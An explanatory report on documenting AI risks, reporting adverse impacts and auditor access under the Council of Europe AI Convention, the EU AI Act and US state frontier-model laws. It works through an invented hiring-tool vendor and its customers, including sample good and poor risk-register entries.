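# Documenting AI risk management, reporting adverse effects publicly, and giving independent auditors access to AI systems

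## Where the three duties come from

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems are increasingly expected to keep written records of the risks they found and what they did about them, to tell the public when a system has done harm, and to let an independent auditor examine the system. All three expectations appear in one paragraph of the commentary to the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, an international treaty meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty is not yet in force, and most of the binding detail comes from elsewhere, chiefly the EU's AI Act and a few US state laws. The treaty's wording is still a sensible place to begin,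 because it is short and the three expectations differ greatly in strength.

### The wording

Article 16 of the Convention requires each state that joins to adopt or keep measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks of AI systems. Under the article's second paragraph, these measures must include documentation "of risks, actual and potential impacts, and the risk management approach" (point (f)) and, "where appropriate", testing before a system's first use and again after any significant modification (point (g)).

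The treaty's Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024) comments on the text article by article, and its paragraph 109 expands on points (f) and (g). Under that paragraph, two kinds of document should be in good order and up to date: technical documentation, and records of risks and adverse impacts. "Where appropriate", these documents "may include public reporting of adverse impacts". Testing may involve giving independent auditors "access to aspects of artificial intelligence systems".

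Documentation is the firmest of the three duties. The treaty makes it compulsory (states' measures "shall" include it), and paragraph 109 adds that there "should" be two sorts of document, both regularly updated. Public reporting is qualified by both "where appropriate" and "may", and Article 16 contains nothing about publication. Auditor access also depends on two conditions, because it is one form that testing may take and testing applies only "where appropriate". As part of testing, access is also tied to the periods before first use and after a big change. A government that wrote good documentation and testing rules but left out public reporting and audits would still have satisfied points (f) and (g) as worded.

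Two other provisions of the Convention narrow the gap a little. Under Article 16(3), adverse impacts and the measures taken against them "should be documented" and should inform risk management. Article 14, on remedies, covers systems that could significantly affect human rights. States must ensure that relevant information about these systems is documented and given to the bodies authorised to see it and, "where appropriate and applicable", to affected people. The information must be detailed enough for those people to contest a decision, but the article does not require its publication.

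A risk is a harm that might happen, whereas an adverse impact is harm that has already happened to people's rights, to their safety or to institutions. The Convention's phrase is narrower and covers only human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Paragraph 109 is about publicly reporting adverse impacts, so it covers only harm that has occurred. A company's list of dangers it foresaw belongs in its records, and the paragraph does not suggest that the company should publish it.

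The Explanatory Report states on its first page that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, although it may help readers understand the provisions. Lawyers still use such reports. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, treats this one as an important source for working out what the obligations mean, as with other Council of Europe treaties. Paragraph 109 of the report is therefore decent evidence of what the negotiators had in mind, but a poor basis for telling a company that it has broken a rule.

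### Whom the treaty binds

The Convention binds states and the EU, which can join as a body, but it does not directly bind companies. Article 1 requires each party to adopt or maintain "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures". Because of the word "maintain", a state may decide that its existing laws are enough.

A state must apply the Convention itself to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For all other private firms, the state must only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and declare how it intends to do so. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". The Explanatory Report states that the obligation is binding, but that states choosing Ukraine's option need not pass new legislation and can use administrative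 or even voluntary measures. The drafters expect these states to develop their approach over time.

Paragraph 107 also lets states consider the capacity of different kinds of firm to meet the requirements, "in particular those regarding documentation and communication with relevant authorities and stakeholders", and adjust the requirements where possible and appropriate. A state could therefore require more documentation from a multinational than from a start-up. The treaty excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights.

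The looseness was deliberate. In 2020 a Council of Europe committee compared an ordinary convention, with concrete obligations and rights for individuals, with a framework convention, which sets broad principles and leaves states to carry them out. According to Stoyanova, the committee saw three reasons for a framework convention: detailed obligations might be premature, more states would agree to be bound, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. Stoyanova reviewed the successive drafts and found that the negotiators then lowered the level of protection further, in part by deciding to regulate private actors only indirectly. It is hard to establish which governments pushed for this, because the drafting group met in confidence and the public records of the plenary sessions do not identify national positions.

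Stoyanova argues that the treaty's abstract obligations can be as robust as detailed ones, because states must also keep AI activities consistent with human rights law, and the treaty's principles can guide how that law develops. She may well be right, but this is a slow route to influence. In the nearer term, the treaty relies largely on reporting by governments. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report what it has done. It must also have at least one independent domestic mechanism to oversee compliance.

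### Signed by many, ratified by one

The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Chișinău, Moldova. In a leaflet from the middle of the year, the Council of Europe counted 21 signatories, including all the G7 members, and only the EU's ratification. The entry for *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database shows the same totals. It lists Albania as the latest signatory, on 15 June 2026, and gives no date of entry into force.

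The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. Four more are needed, including at least three from members. Fifteen members have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other signatories are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU country has signed in its own name, so France, Germany and Italy are presumably counted among the G7 signatories through the EU's signature.

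The Convention creates no working obligations until the remaining ratifications arrive. Under general treaty law, signatories should avoid acts that would defeat its purpose, but this doesn't require them to write documentation rules. The EU's ratification still matters because the accompanying declaration, reproduced in the Treaty Database, states that the EU will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors through the AI Act. For a company selling in the EU, complying with Article 16 therefore mostly means, in practice, doing what the AI Act requires.

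### What each duty is for

An invented case makes the purposes easier to see. Pellam, a company of forty people, makes a hiring tool called Shortlister. The tool reads job applications and gives each one a score from 0 to 100, using a large language model that Pellam licenses from a much bigger company. Dunmore, a grocery chain, interviews only the applicants who score above 70. In the EU's vocabulary Pellam is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system or model and places it on the market. Dunmore is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. (US state laws say "developer" where the EU says "provider".)

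In March a Pellam engineer notices that applicants with a gap of more than a year in their work history score about six points lower than otherwise similar applicants. A product manager decides the difference is acceptable, and the tool goes on sale. By October Dunmore has interviewed almost nobody returning to work after raising children.

Suppose first that Pellam kept no records. Pellam can blame Dunmore's cut-off of 70, Dunmore can blame the tool, and both can blame the licensed model. Records exist to prevent this. The drafters of the Explanatory Report wanted "clear lines of responsibility" and the ability to trace decisions back to specific people or organisations when a system does harm. The two kinds of document in paragraph 109 do different parts of that work:

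- The risk-management record is the dated record of which risks Pellam identified, how it rated them, what it did, and who accepted what remained. Here it would show the March finding and the product manager's name. (The Council of Europe has published its own method for the underlying assessment, known as HUDERIA.)
- The technical documentation describes how Pellam built and tested Shortlister and where its limits lie, in enough detail for an outsider to check. It would show which past applications the tool learned from and whether anyone tested for career gaps at all.

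Public reporting serves people who will never see those files. Paragraph 109 gives no reason for it, but the Explanatory Report's comments on transparency suggest one: information lets the people concerned contest a system's use or its results. An applicant whom Dunmore turned down cannot know that a career gap took six points off their score, and so has no reason to complain. Other employers using Shortlister could look for the same pattern in their own interviews, and a rival firm training on similar applications could look for it in its own product. The Explanatory Report also acknowledges that publishing may conflict with privacy, trade secrets, national security or the rights of third parties, and that states have to balance these interests. A report on Shortlister could describe the effect on returning parents without revealing how the scoring works, but one detailed enough for a rival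 to reproduce the fault might reveal a good deal about the scoring.

Access for auditors addresses a different worry, that Pellam's files contain only what Pellam thought to test and chose to write down. An outsider could submit pairs of applications, identical except for the career gap, and compare Shortlister's scores. This would be an evaluation, a test of what a model or system does. An audit is a broader, independent check of a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, and it ends in a signed report. An auditor might use the paired applications as evidence, but would also ask whether the product manager had the authority to accept the risk, whether the documentation matches the version on sale, and by what standard six points is too many.

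The drafters list "audit and certification programmes" among many forms of oversight, alongside regulators, technical standards and public consultation, but do not make audits the preferred form. Paragraph 109 also does not define what makes an auditor "independent" or how much "aspects of" a system covers. The latter could range from submitting applications and reading scores to inspecting the model's internal workings.

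### The laws that bind companies

Since the treaty is addressed to governments, Pellam has to look elsewhere for its actual duties. Four laws matter most.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the EU AI Act as the "first-ever legal framework on AI". The Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, which are those in listed uses such as hiring, credit and policing, or those that are safety parts of regulated products. It sets separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their own systems. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models, roughly the models that take the most computing power to train, to publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar publication and reporting duties. Illinois's SB 315 also requires regular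 independent audits.

Parts of the AI Act apply from different dates, and its rules on AI models became enforceable in August 2026, as reported in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Shortlister is a hiring tool, so it falls in the Act's high-risk category. The three state laws cover companies that train the largest models, so they could apply to the firm that supplies Pellam's language model but would not apply to Pellam.

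## Working out who owes what, and from when

Pellam, the invented vendor of the hiring tool Shortlister, cannot know which records it must keep, or which authority it answers to, until it has established some facts about itself. Its customers and its model supplier are in the same position. Five questions settle most cases, and this is a sensible order to take them in:

1. Role: does the organisation provide the system or model, or only use it?
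2. Use: what is the system for?
3. Computing power: how many operations went into training the model, counting later fine-tuning?
4. Revenue: how much did the organisation and its affiliates earn last year?
5. Place: where does it sell or operate, and where do people use the output?

Under the EU AI Act, an organisation's duties depend mostly on its role and on how the AI is used. Computing power matters only for models, and revenue matters mainly for fines and for the relief that smaller firms get. Under the US state laws, computing power and revenue decide who is covered, regardless of how the AI is used.

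### The example in 2028

From here on, the example takes place in 2028. Pellam is based in the EU, still has forty staff, and has a turnover of €4 million. Shortlister first goes on sale in April, a few weeks after the product manager accepted the six-point penalty for career gaps. Pellam's customers include Dunmore, the grocery chain, and a bigger one, Halvern, a publicly owned hospital group in Ireland that receives 12,000 job applications a year. Halvern's recruiters rank the applicants for each vacancy by their Shortlister score and read from the top.

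The language model inside Shortlister comes from Arkwell, a Californian developer that also does business in New York and Illinois. Arkwell trained the model with 3×10^26 computing operations and earned $2 billion in 2027.

### The classes in the EU AI Act

An organisation that has someone else develop a system or model, and then markets it under its own name, also counts as a provider under the Act, whether or not it charges money. Someone who uses a system only for personal purposes is not a deployer. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the Act applies globally to companies that place AI on the EU market. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it, so a vendor in Boston that scores applications for a hospital in Dublin is covered.

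A system can be high-risk in two ways. First, its use can be listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas. The employment entry, for example, includes systems meant for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates. Second, the system can be a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this second category. AI that serves only convenience, automation or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

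A provider may treat a system on the list as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The provider must write that assessment down before the sale and register the system. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption, and scoring each applicant's suitability is profiling.

The Act has separate rules for models. Providers of general-purpose AI models have duties on documentation and copyright, and those whose models pose systemic risk have further duties, including evaluations, risk reduction and incident reports. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10^25 operations, although the provider can contest this and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. One product can therefore involve two providers with different duties. Arkwell is responsible for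 the model, and Pellam for the hiring system built on it.

### The dates after July 2026

The amending regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, the part of the Act with the most paperwork. The main dates are now these:

| Duty under the EU AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| The eight original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (enforceable since August 2026) |
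| Transparency rules for chatbots and synthetic content | 2 August 2026; systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark synthetic output |
| Two new prohibitions, on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, including hiring | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

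The European Union said in the recitals that it delayed the rules because both the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were late. Enforcing the requirements before anyone had explained how to meet them would have cost firms a good deal. Because of the delay, hiring tools operate for another sixteen months without these particular safeguards.

The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* calls "the AI Act was delayed" a misleading summary, and the Official Journal text supports this. The original prohibitions, the duties for general-purpose models and the transparency rules all kept their dates. The duty to train staff also stayed in force but was weakened. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, and now they must take measures to support that understanding.

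The duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, in Article 73 of the Act, has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The regulation postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in another chapter. But the duty has almost nothing to apply to before December 2027, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed.

Pellam's high-risk duties depend on when it first sold Shortlister. Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the recitals, one unit lawfully sold before the deadline exempts every later unit of the same type and model. If Pellam had sold one licence in November 2027, it could have kept selling an unchanged Shortlister for years with none of the high-risk duties. It first sold the tool in April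 2028, so all of them apply from that first sale.

This gives vendors a reason to ship early and then leave the design unchanged. The grace period probably won't protect many of them for long, since software of this kind changes often, but the regulation does not define a "significant" change, so disputes over particular updates seem likely. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The regulation also leaves unclear whether a public hospital group counts as a public authority.

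### Relief for smaller firms, and fines

With forty staff, Pellam is a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME), a category that ends at 250 staff and has financial limits as well. The 2026 regulation gives such firms three kinds of help:

- They may supply the technical documentation on a simplified form, which the bodies that certify systems must accept. The Commission has to produce the form, but the regulation sets no deadline for it.
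- They may meet parts of the quality-management duty in a simplified way, provided they have no partner or linked companies. Only the very smallest firms had this option before.
- National authorities must take their interests and economic viability into account when setting penalties.

Small mid-caps, the EU's term for companies that have just outgrown the SME definition, can use the documentation form but not the simplified quality management. These options don't exempt anyone from a duty or give small firms extra time to comply.

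The fines have three levels. A prohibited practice can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Breaches of most other duties, including those on high-risk systems, can cost up to €15 million or 3%, and misleading an authority can cost up to €7.5 million or 1%. The ceiling is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for an SME. The 2026 regulation extended the lower ceiling to small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices. Pellam's ceiling for a faulty technical file is therefore 3% of its €4 million turnover, or €120,000. Halvern may face no fine, since each EU country decides to what extent it will fine public bodies.

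National authorities supervise Pellam and Halvern. The Commission supervises Arkwell's model through its AI Office and could fine Arkwell up to 3% of its turnover, about $60 million. If Arkwell built a hiring tool on its own model, the AI Office would supervise that too, because it is now the sole supervisor of most systems whose model and application come from the same company or group.

### Three state laws for the largest developers

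The US has no federal counterpart to the EU Act, and the state laws closest to it cover a much smaller group of companies. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538, formerly SB 315).

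| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois Public Act 104-0538 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates | Same | Same |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |
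| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General; the state emergency agency levies the daily penalty |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and Attorney General |
| Disclosure statement (ownership and contacts) | None | Every two years | Every year |

The law firm Alston & Bird gives the start date for California's law, which the statute's text omits. New York's law reached its final form on 27 March 2026, when the governor signed an amendment, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

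Each law has two tiers of duties. Any frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report with a new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also publish a frontier AI framework, its written protocols for catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would have to publish the transparency report, but would not face the fines in the table for failing to do so.

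Illinois requires the disclosure statement, the transparency reports and the incident reports from 1 January 2027, but does not require the framework or the yearly independent audit until a year later. A large developer releasing a model in 2027 must therefore summarise risk assessments carried out under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should cause little trouble in practice, because California has required such a framework since January 2026.

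None of these laws would help an applicant whom Shortlister marked down. All three define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain unsupervised criminal conduct by a model, or a model escaping control. Unfair treatment of returning parents does not meet this definition, however many people it affects.

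The laws could change before 2028. The California Legislature requires a yearly review, starting in January 2027, of whether the definitions still fit the frontier of AI development, so the 10^26 and $500 million figures may change. Congress could also override the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a House draft that would do so, and AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* described "withering criticism" of it from members of both parties. AP also found no sign that the White House had carried out its threat to sue states over their AI laws. In late September, 26 attorneys general were still asking Congress to regulate the industry and let the states keep overseeing it, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026).

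### Classifying the three organisations

Pellam is the provider of a high-risk system. Hiring is a listed use, the exemption does not apply because Shortlister profiles people, and the tool went on sale after 2 December 2027. Pellam therefore needed a risk-management record, a technical file and a conformity assessment before the first sale, and must monitor the tool afterwards. The state laws do not cover it.

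Halvern is a deployer, so it must follow Pellam's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is using the system. Because it is a public body, it must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before it starts using the system. These duties don't depend on the number of applications, which is 12,000. A clinic with twelve applicants a year would be in the same class, although a fault in the tool would harm fewer people there.

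Arkwell is in the top class everywhere. Its 3×10^26 operations are thirty times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and three times the state threshold, and its revenue is four times the $500 million threshold. By 2028 it owes a framework in all three states and an independent audit in Illinois. A first violation in any of these states would cost at most $1 million, or 0.05% of its revenue, so the EU's maximum penalty of $60 million is the more serious threat. Under the amended Article 25(4) of the EU Act, Arkwell and Pellam must also agree in writing what information and technical access Pellam needs to comply.

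### How organisations end up in the wrong class

A deployer can become a provider without noticing. Article 25(1) of the EU Act describes three ways for this to happen, and Halvern could plausibly do any of them:

- It puts its own name on Shortlister, calling it "Halvern Match" on the careers page. The code is unchanged, but Halvern is now the provider.
- It retrains Shortlister on ten years of its own hiring decisions. This is a substantial modification if Pellam's original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance. Changing a setting that Pellam planned for, such as a cut-off score, would not count.
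- It drops Shortlister and has recruiters paste applications into a general-purpose chatbot, asking for a ranking. The chatbot was not a high-risk system, but on the usual reading Halvern has given it a high-risk purpose and becomes the provider of the result.

The chatbot case is probably the easiest to fall into, because nobody buys or builds anything, and it leaves Halvern worst off. Normally the original provider must help the new one. The European Union specified in 2026 that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and ways of failing, and access for testing. A provider that fails to help can now be fined. But the original provider has no duty to help if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can put this in its terms of use, and Halvern would then have to document a system it did not build and cannot inspect.

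Developers also make mistakes, mostly in arithmetic. All three state laws count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company that used 0.8×10^26 operations for the first run and 0.3×10^26 for reinforcement learning has a frontier model at 1.1×10^26, even though neither stage reaches the threshold alone. Similarly, a small laboratory owned by a large group must count the group's revenue as well as its own. A developer that stops at 5×10^25 operations is below the threshold in all three states but has used five times the EU's threshold.

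It is harder to say who is covered if Pellam fine-tunes Arkwell's model on a few thousand old applications. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who has personally used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power, so Pellam is clearly not one. The Illinois definition is looser and covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model" using that much power. Read literally, this might include Pellam if Arkwell's original training run counts toward the threshold. The legislature almost certainly did not intend that, and Pellam's revenue would keep it out of the upper tier anyway, but a cautious lawyer would want the state to confirm that Pellam is not covered.

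## Keeping the risk-management record

Pellam, Halvern and Arkwell must each keep a different kind of risk-management record. Pellam's covers Shortlister as a product, Halvern's covers the tool's use in its hospitals, and Arkwell's covers catastrophic risks from its models. The method is much the same for all three, and Pellam's version is the easiest to follow.

### The eight steps

A record consists of a description of the system and one entry for each risk. Pellam can build it in eight steps:

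1. Describe the context: what Shortlister does, who uses it, whose applications it scores, and how directly the score decides who gets an interview.
2. Identify the risks, both from normal use and from misuse that Pellam can reasonably foresee, such as an employer rejecting everyone below a fixed score unread.
3. Rate each risk and attach the evidence for the rating.
4. Choose measures against it, and note the options turned down.
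5. Test the system with those measures in place, against a metric and a threshold fixed beforehand.
6. Accept or refuse the residual risk, which is whatever remains after the measures. Refusing means changing the tool, narrowing its use or not selling it.
7. Name the person responsible for the risk and the person who accepted the remainder.
8. Set the date of the next review, and the events that would bring it forward.

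The order matters most at step 5, because passing the test proves nothing if Pellam picks its threshold after seeing the result. The last step matters because the first assessment goes out of date. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report calls it "only a first, albeit critical, step" in a longer process, since the system and the conditions of its use keep changing.

### Rating a risk

The Explanatory Report names four factors that an assessment should take into account: severity, probability, duration and reversibility. HUDERIA, the assessment method mentioned earlier, goes into more detail. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) splits severity into scale, scope and reversibility, and counts duration as part of scope. For Shortlister's habit of marking down career gaps, the factors work out like this:

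- Scale is how serious the harm is for a person who suffers it. An applicant loses the chance of a job, which is serious, though less so than an injury.
- Scope is how many people the harm reaches, and which ones. HUDERIA gives the example of an employment agency that filters about 10,000 applicants a year, and calls that number moderate. It also asks what share of a group is exposed. Returning parents may be a small part of all applicants, but the penalty could reach nearly all of them.
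- Duration is how long the effects last. A missed job can hold back someone's earnings for years.
- Reversibility is how far anyone can restore the person to their earlier position. Halvern could re-read a rejected application while the post is open, but not once someone else has the job.
- Probability is how likely the harm is. Here it is close to certain, because an engineer has already measured the penalty.

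The Council of Europe does not prescribe how to combine these factors, so an organisation may use a formula, a risk matrix or a set of rules. Many matrices multiply severity by probability, each on a scale of 1 to 5, which loses information. A rare disaster (5 × 1) and a constant nuisance (1 × 5) both score 5, although they call for different measures. Pellam should therefore keep the separate ratings in the entry even if it also calculates a combined score.

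HUDERIA's first stage, the context-based risk analysis or COBRA, helps an organisation collect the facts behind these ratings. The Council of Europe approved the resources for it on 25 February 2026, a year after the methodology itself. Resources A, B and C contain 34 questions about where the system will work, how its makers designed it and how people will use it. Resource E describes seventeen areas of concern, from physical integrity to the rule of law, and Resource F matches them to sectors. (The drafters considered a Resource D but left it out.)

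Several of the questions fit Shortlister closely. One is whether the data come from a field with a history of discrimination, and the example given is a screening tool trained on past hiring decisions. Another is whether the developers chose performance measures beyond accuracy, since a tool can be accurate overall and still make most of its mistakes about one group. A third is how closely the output is tied to a decision. A related question concerns "illusory" oversight, where a human nominally supervises a task that the system actually carries out. Halvern's recruiters could easily end up in that position if they never read past the first page of the ranking.

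COBRA ends with a triage. A low-risk system can skip the remaining stages, while a serious risk may justify consulting the people affected and doing a fuller assessment. At this point the organisation also answers HUDERIA's "zero questions" about whether it should build or use the system at all, such as whether existing methods would solve the problem better.

The resources come without scores or weights, so two teams could answer all 34 questions identically and still disagree about the risk. The Council of Europe does not present them as best practice or as minimum standards. HUDERIA's outline of a mitigation plan has columns for the area of concern, the risk, the result of the assessment and the chosen measure, but none for an owner, a date or the evidence. The accompanying text asks for clear responsibilities and a monitoring plan, so anyone who copies the outline should add the missing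 columns.

### What has to be in writing

Pellam will come across several other frameworks, and vendors and consultants don't always make clear which of them are law. The main ones are Article 9 of the EU AI Act, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and two international standards from ISO and IEC.

| | What it asks an organisation to write down | Binding? |
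|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from misuse; risks found after sale; measures; tests against thresholds set beforehand; acceptance of the residual risk | Yes, for providers of high-risk systems |
| NIST framework | Purpose and context; the organisation's risk tolerance; likelihood and size of each impact; test methods; risks it cannot measure; residual risks passed on to buyers and users | No |
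| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk criteria and assessments; a treatment plan; reasons for including or leaving out each control; management's acceptance of residual risk | No, unless a contract requires it |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance on impact assessments: the system, its data and setting, the people affected, benefits, harms and measures | No |
| HUDERIA | Context, risk factors, ratings and a mitigation plan | No |

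Only Article 9 binds Pellam by law. An outside body can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, and large customers may insist on a certificate. But a certificate doesn't by itself give Pellam a legal presumption that it complies with the AI Act. Pellam would get that presumption only by following standards that the EU has formally adopted for that purpose.

The voluntary frameworks are still useful for filling gaps. The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires providers to document their risk management, but it doesn't prescribe a form for the record or mention rejected options. ISO/IEC 42001 comes close to covering rejected options because it includes the reasons for leaving out a control. NIST's request to record risks that an organisation cannot measure is also worth following, because readers may otherwise assume that unrecorded risks don't exist.

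Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. If Halvern's managers simply prefer to hire men, that risk is therefore outside Pellam's record.

### A complete entry for Shortlister

In early March 2028, before the first sale, Pellam runs Shortlister on 4,000 old applications that played no part in its training. Half came from men and half from women. With a cut-off score of 70, the tool shortlists 360 men (18%) and 330 women (16.5%). The selection ratio is the lower group's rate divided by the higher group's:

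16.5% ÷ 18% = 0.92

Pellam has set itself a floor of 0.80, so the tool passes. A complete entry might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The tool scores women below equally suitable men, partly because it marks down career gaps of over a year |
| Context | First release; customers shortlist applicants who score above 70 |
| People affected | Women; anyone returning to work after caring for someone or being ill |
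| Evidence | Ratio 0.92 on 4,000 applications; a career gap costs about six points compared with similar applicants |
| Rating | Scale: serious. Scope: all customers' applicants, 12,000 a year at one expected customer. Duration: possibly years. Reversibility: low once a post is filled. Probability: near certain for the gap penalty, uncertain for women overall |
| Threshold | Ratio of at least 0.80, set on 14 February, before the test |
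| Options rejected | Hiding job dates, because the tool could no longer check minimum experience; delaying the launch to retrain the tool, because it would cost three months' sales |
| Measures chosen | Tell customers about the penalty; advise them to read applications with gaps that score 60 to 70; retrain by September |
| Not tested | Ratio for applicants with career gaps; ethnicity; disability; other cut-offs |
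| Decision | Residual risk accepted on 20 March by the product manager (named) |
| Owner | Head of engineering (named) |
| Next review | 1 September, or at once if any customer's ratio falls below 0.85 or Arkwell changes the model |

The floor is a choice because neither the AI Act nor EU discrimination law sets a number. The 0.80 figure, often called the four-fifths rule, comes from guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978. The agencies meant it as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination, and their guidelines say a smaller difference may also count. Shortlister could have shortlisted only 288 women against 360 men and still passed with a floor of 0.80, but its actual result would have failed with a floor of 0.95. Pellam should record why it picked 0.80, and being the usual figure is a weak reason for a tool sold in Ireland.

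The entry should also state how uncertain the ratio is. With 2,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 1.05, so the result is consistent with both no difference and a difference at the floor. A test on 200 people per group could have produced the same 0.92, but Pellam could have concluded very little from it.

A good overall ratio can also hide a bad ratio for a particular group. Suppose that 400 of the 4,000 applicants had a long career gap, and that the tool shortlisted 40 of them, or 10%. It would then have shortlisted 650 of the other 3,600, or 18%. The ratio for people with gaps would be 0.55, far below the floor, while the ratio for women would still be 0.92. Pellam already knew about the six-point penalty, so the missing test is the weakest part of its entry, although Pellam does disclose there that the test is missing.

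Pellam may have had a legal reason to be cautious about some of the other tests. Data on ethnicity and disability fall into special categories under EU data protection law, which are subject to the strictest rules. An exception, which the EU moved into a new Article 4a of the AI Act in 2026, lets a provider process such data to find and correct bias where this is strictly necessary, but the provider must explain in its data-processing records why other data would not be enough. Sex is not a special category, so Pellam could run its main test without the exception.

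An entry can be complete and still record a decision that breaks the law. Under Article 9(5), the provider must first eliminate or reduce a risk through design "in as far as technically feasible". It then adds controls for risks that design cannot eliminate, and gives customers information. Pellam's entry shows that retraining was feasible and that the company put it off to protect three months of sales.

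How serious this is depends on how strictly one reads the requirement that residual risk be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 doesn't say what makes a risk acceptable. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects acceptability to an older test from safety law, under which risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". That test would let Pellam weigh the cost of a delay against the harm it prevents. But "technically feasible" makes no allowance for cost, and on a literal reading Pellam should have retrained the tool first. A cautious provider would plan for the literal reading until a court or the Commission settles the point.

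### What a bad entry looks like

The same risk often appears in a record like this: "Bias. Severity 3, likelihood 2, score 6 (medium). Mitigation: fairness testing and human oversight. Status: closed." Suppose Pellam's file contains this entry, dated 9 May 2028, several weeks after the first sale.

- The ratings have no evidence behind them. Nobody can tell what a 3 means, which groups Pellam tested or what the result was.
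- Pellam wrote the entry after the decision, so it can only justify the launch and cannot have informed it. The file's version history will usually reveal this, even if someone has typed an earlier date at the top.
- It contains no rejected options. A reader cannot see that retraining was possible, or that anyone considered it.
- It has no owner. When returning parents stop getting interviews in October, nobody at Pellam has the job of noticing.

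The word "closed" is a warning sign too. Article 9 describes risk management as a continuous process over the system's whole life, so an entry for a tool still on sale should have a next review date. (How to update the files and how long to keep them belongs with the technical documentation.)

### The deployer's version

For Halvern's fundamental rights impact assessment, the European Commission's *Article 27* page lists six parts, which Halvern could fill in as follows:

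- the process: recruiters rank the applicants for each vacancy by score and read from the top;
- the period and frequency of use: all year, for about 12,000 applications;
- the people likely to be affected: all applicants, and especially those returning after a break;
- the specific risks of harm to them, using what Pellam has disclosed about the six-point penalty;
- human oversight: which recruiters may overrule the ranking, and when they should;
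- what happens if the harm occurs: who suspends the tool, and how applicants can complain.

Halvern then notifies the national market surveillance authority of the results, using a questionnaire template that the AI Office must develop. Many deployers must also write a data protection impact assessment under EU privacy law. Since the 2026 amendments, Halvern can refer to the relevant sections of that document or copy them in.

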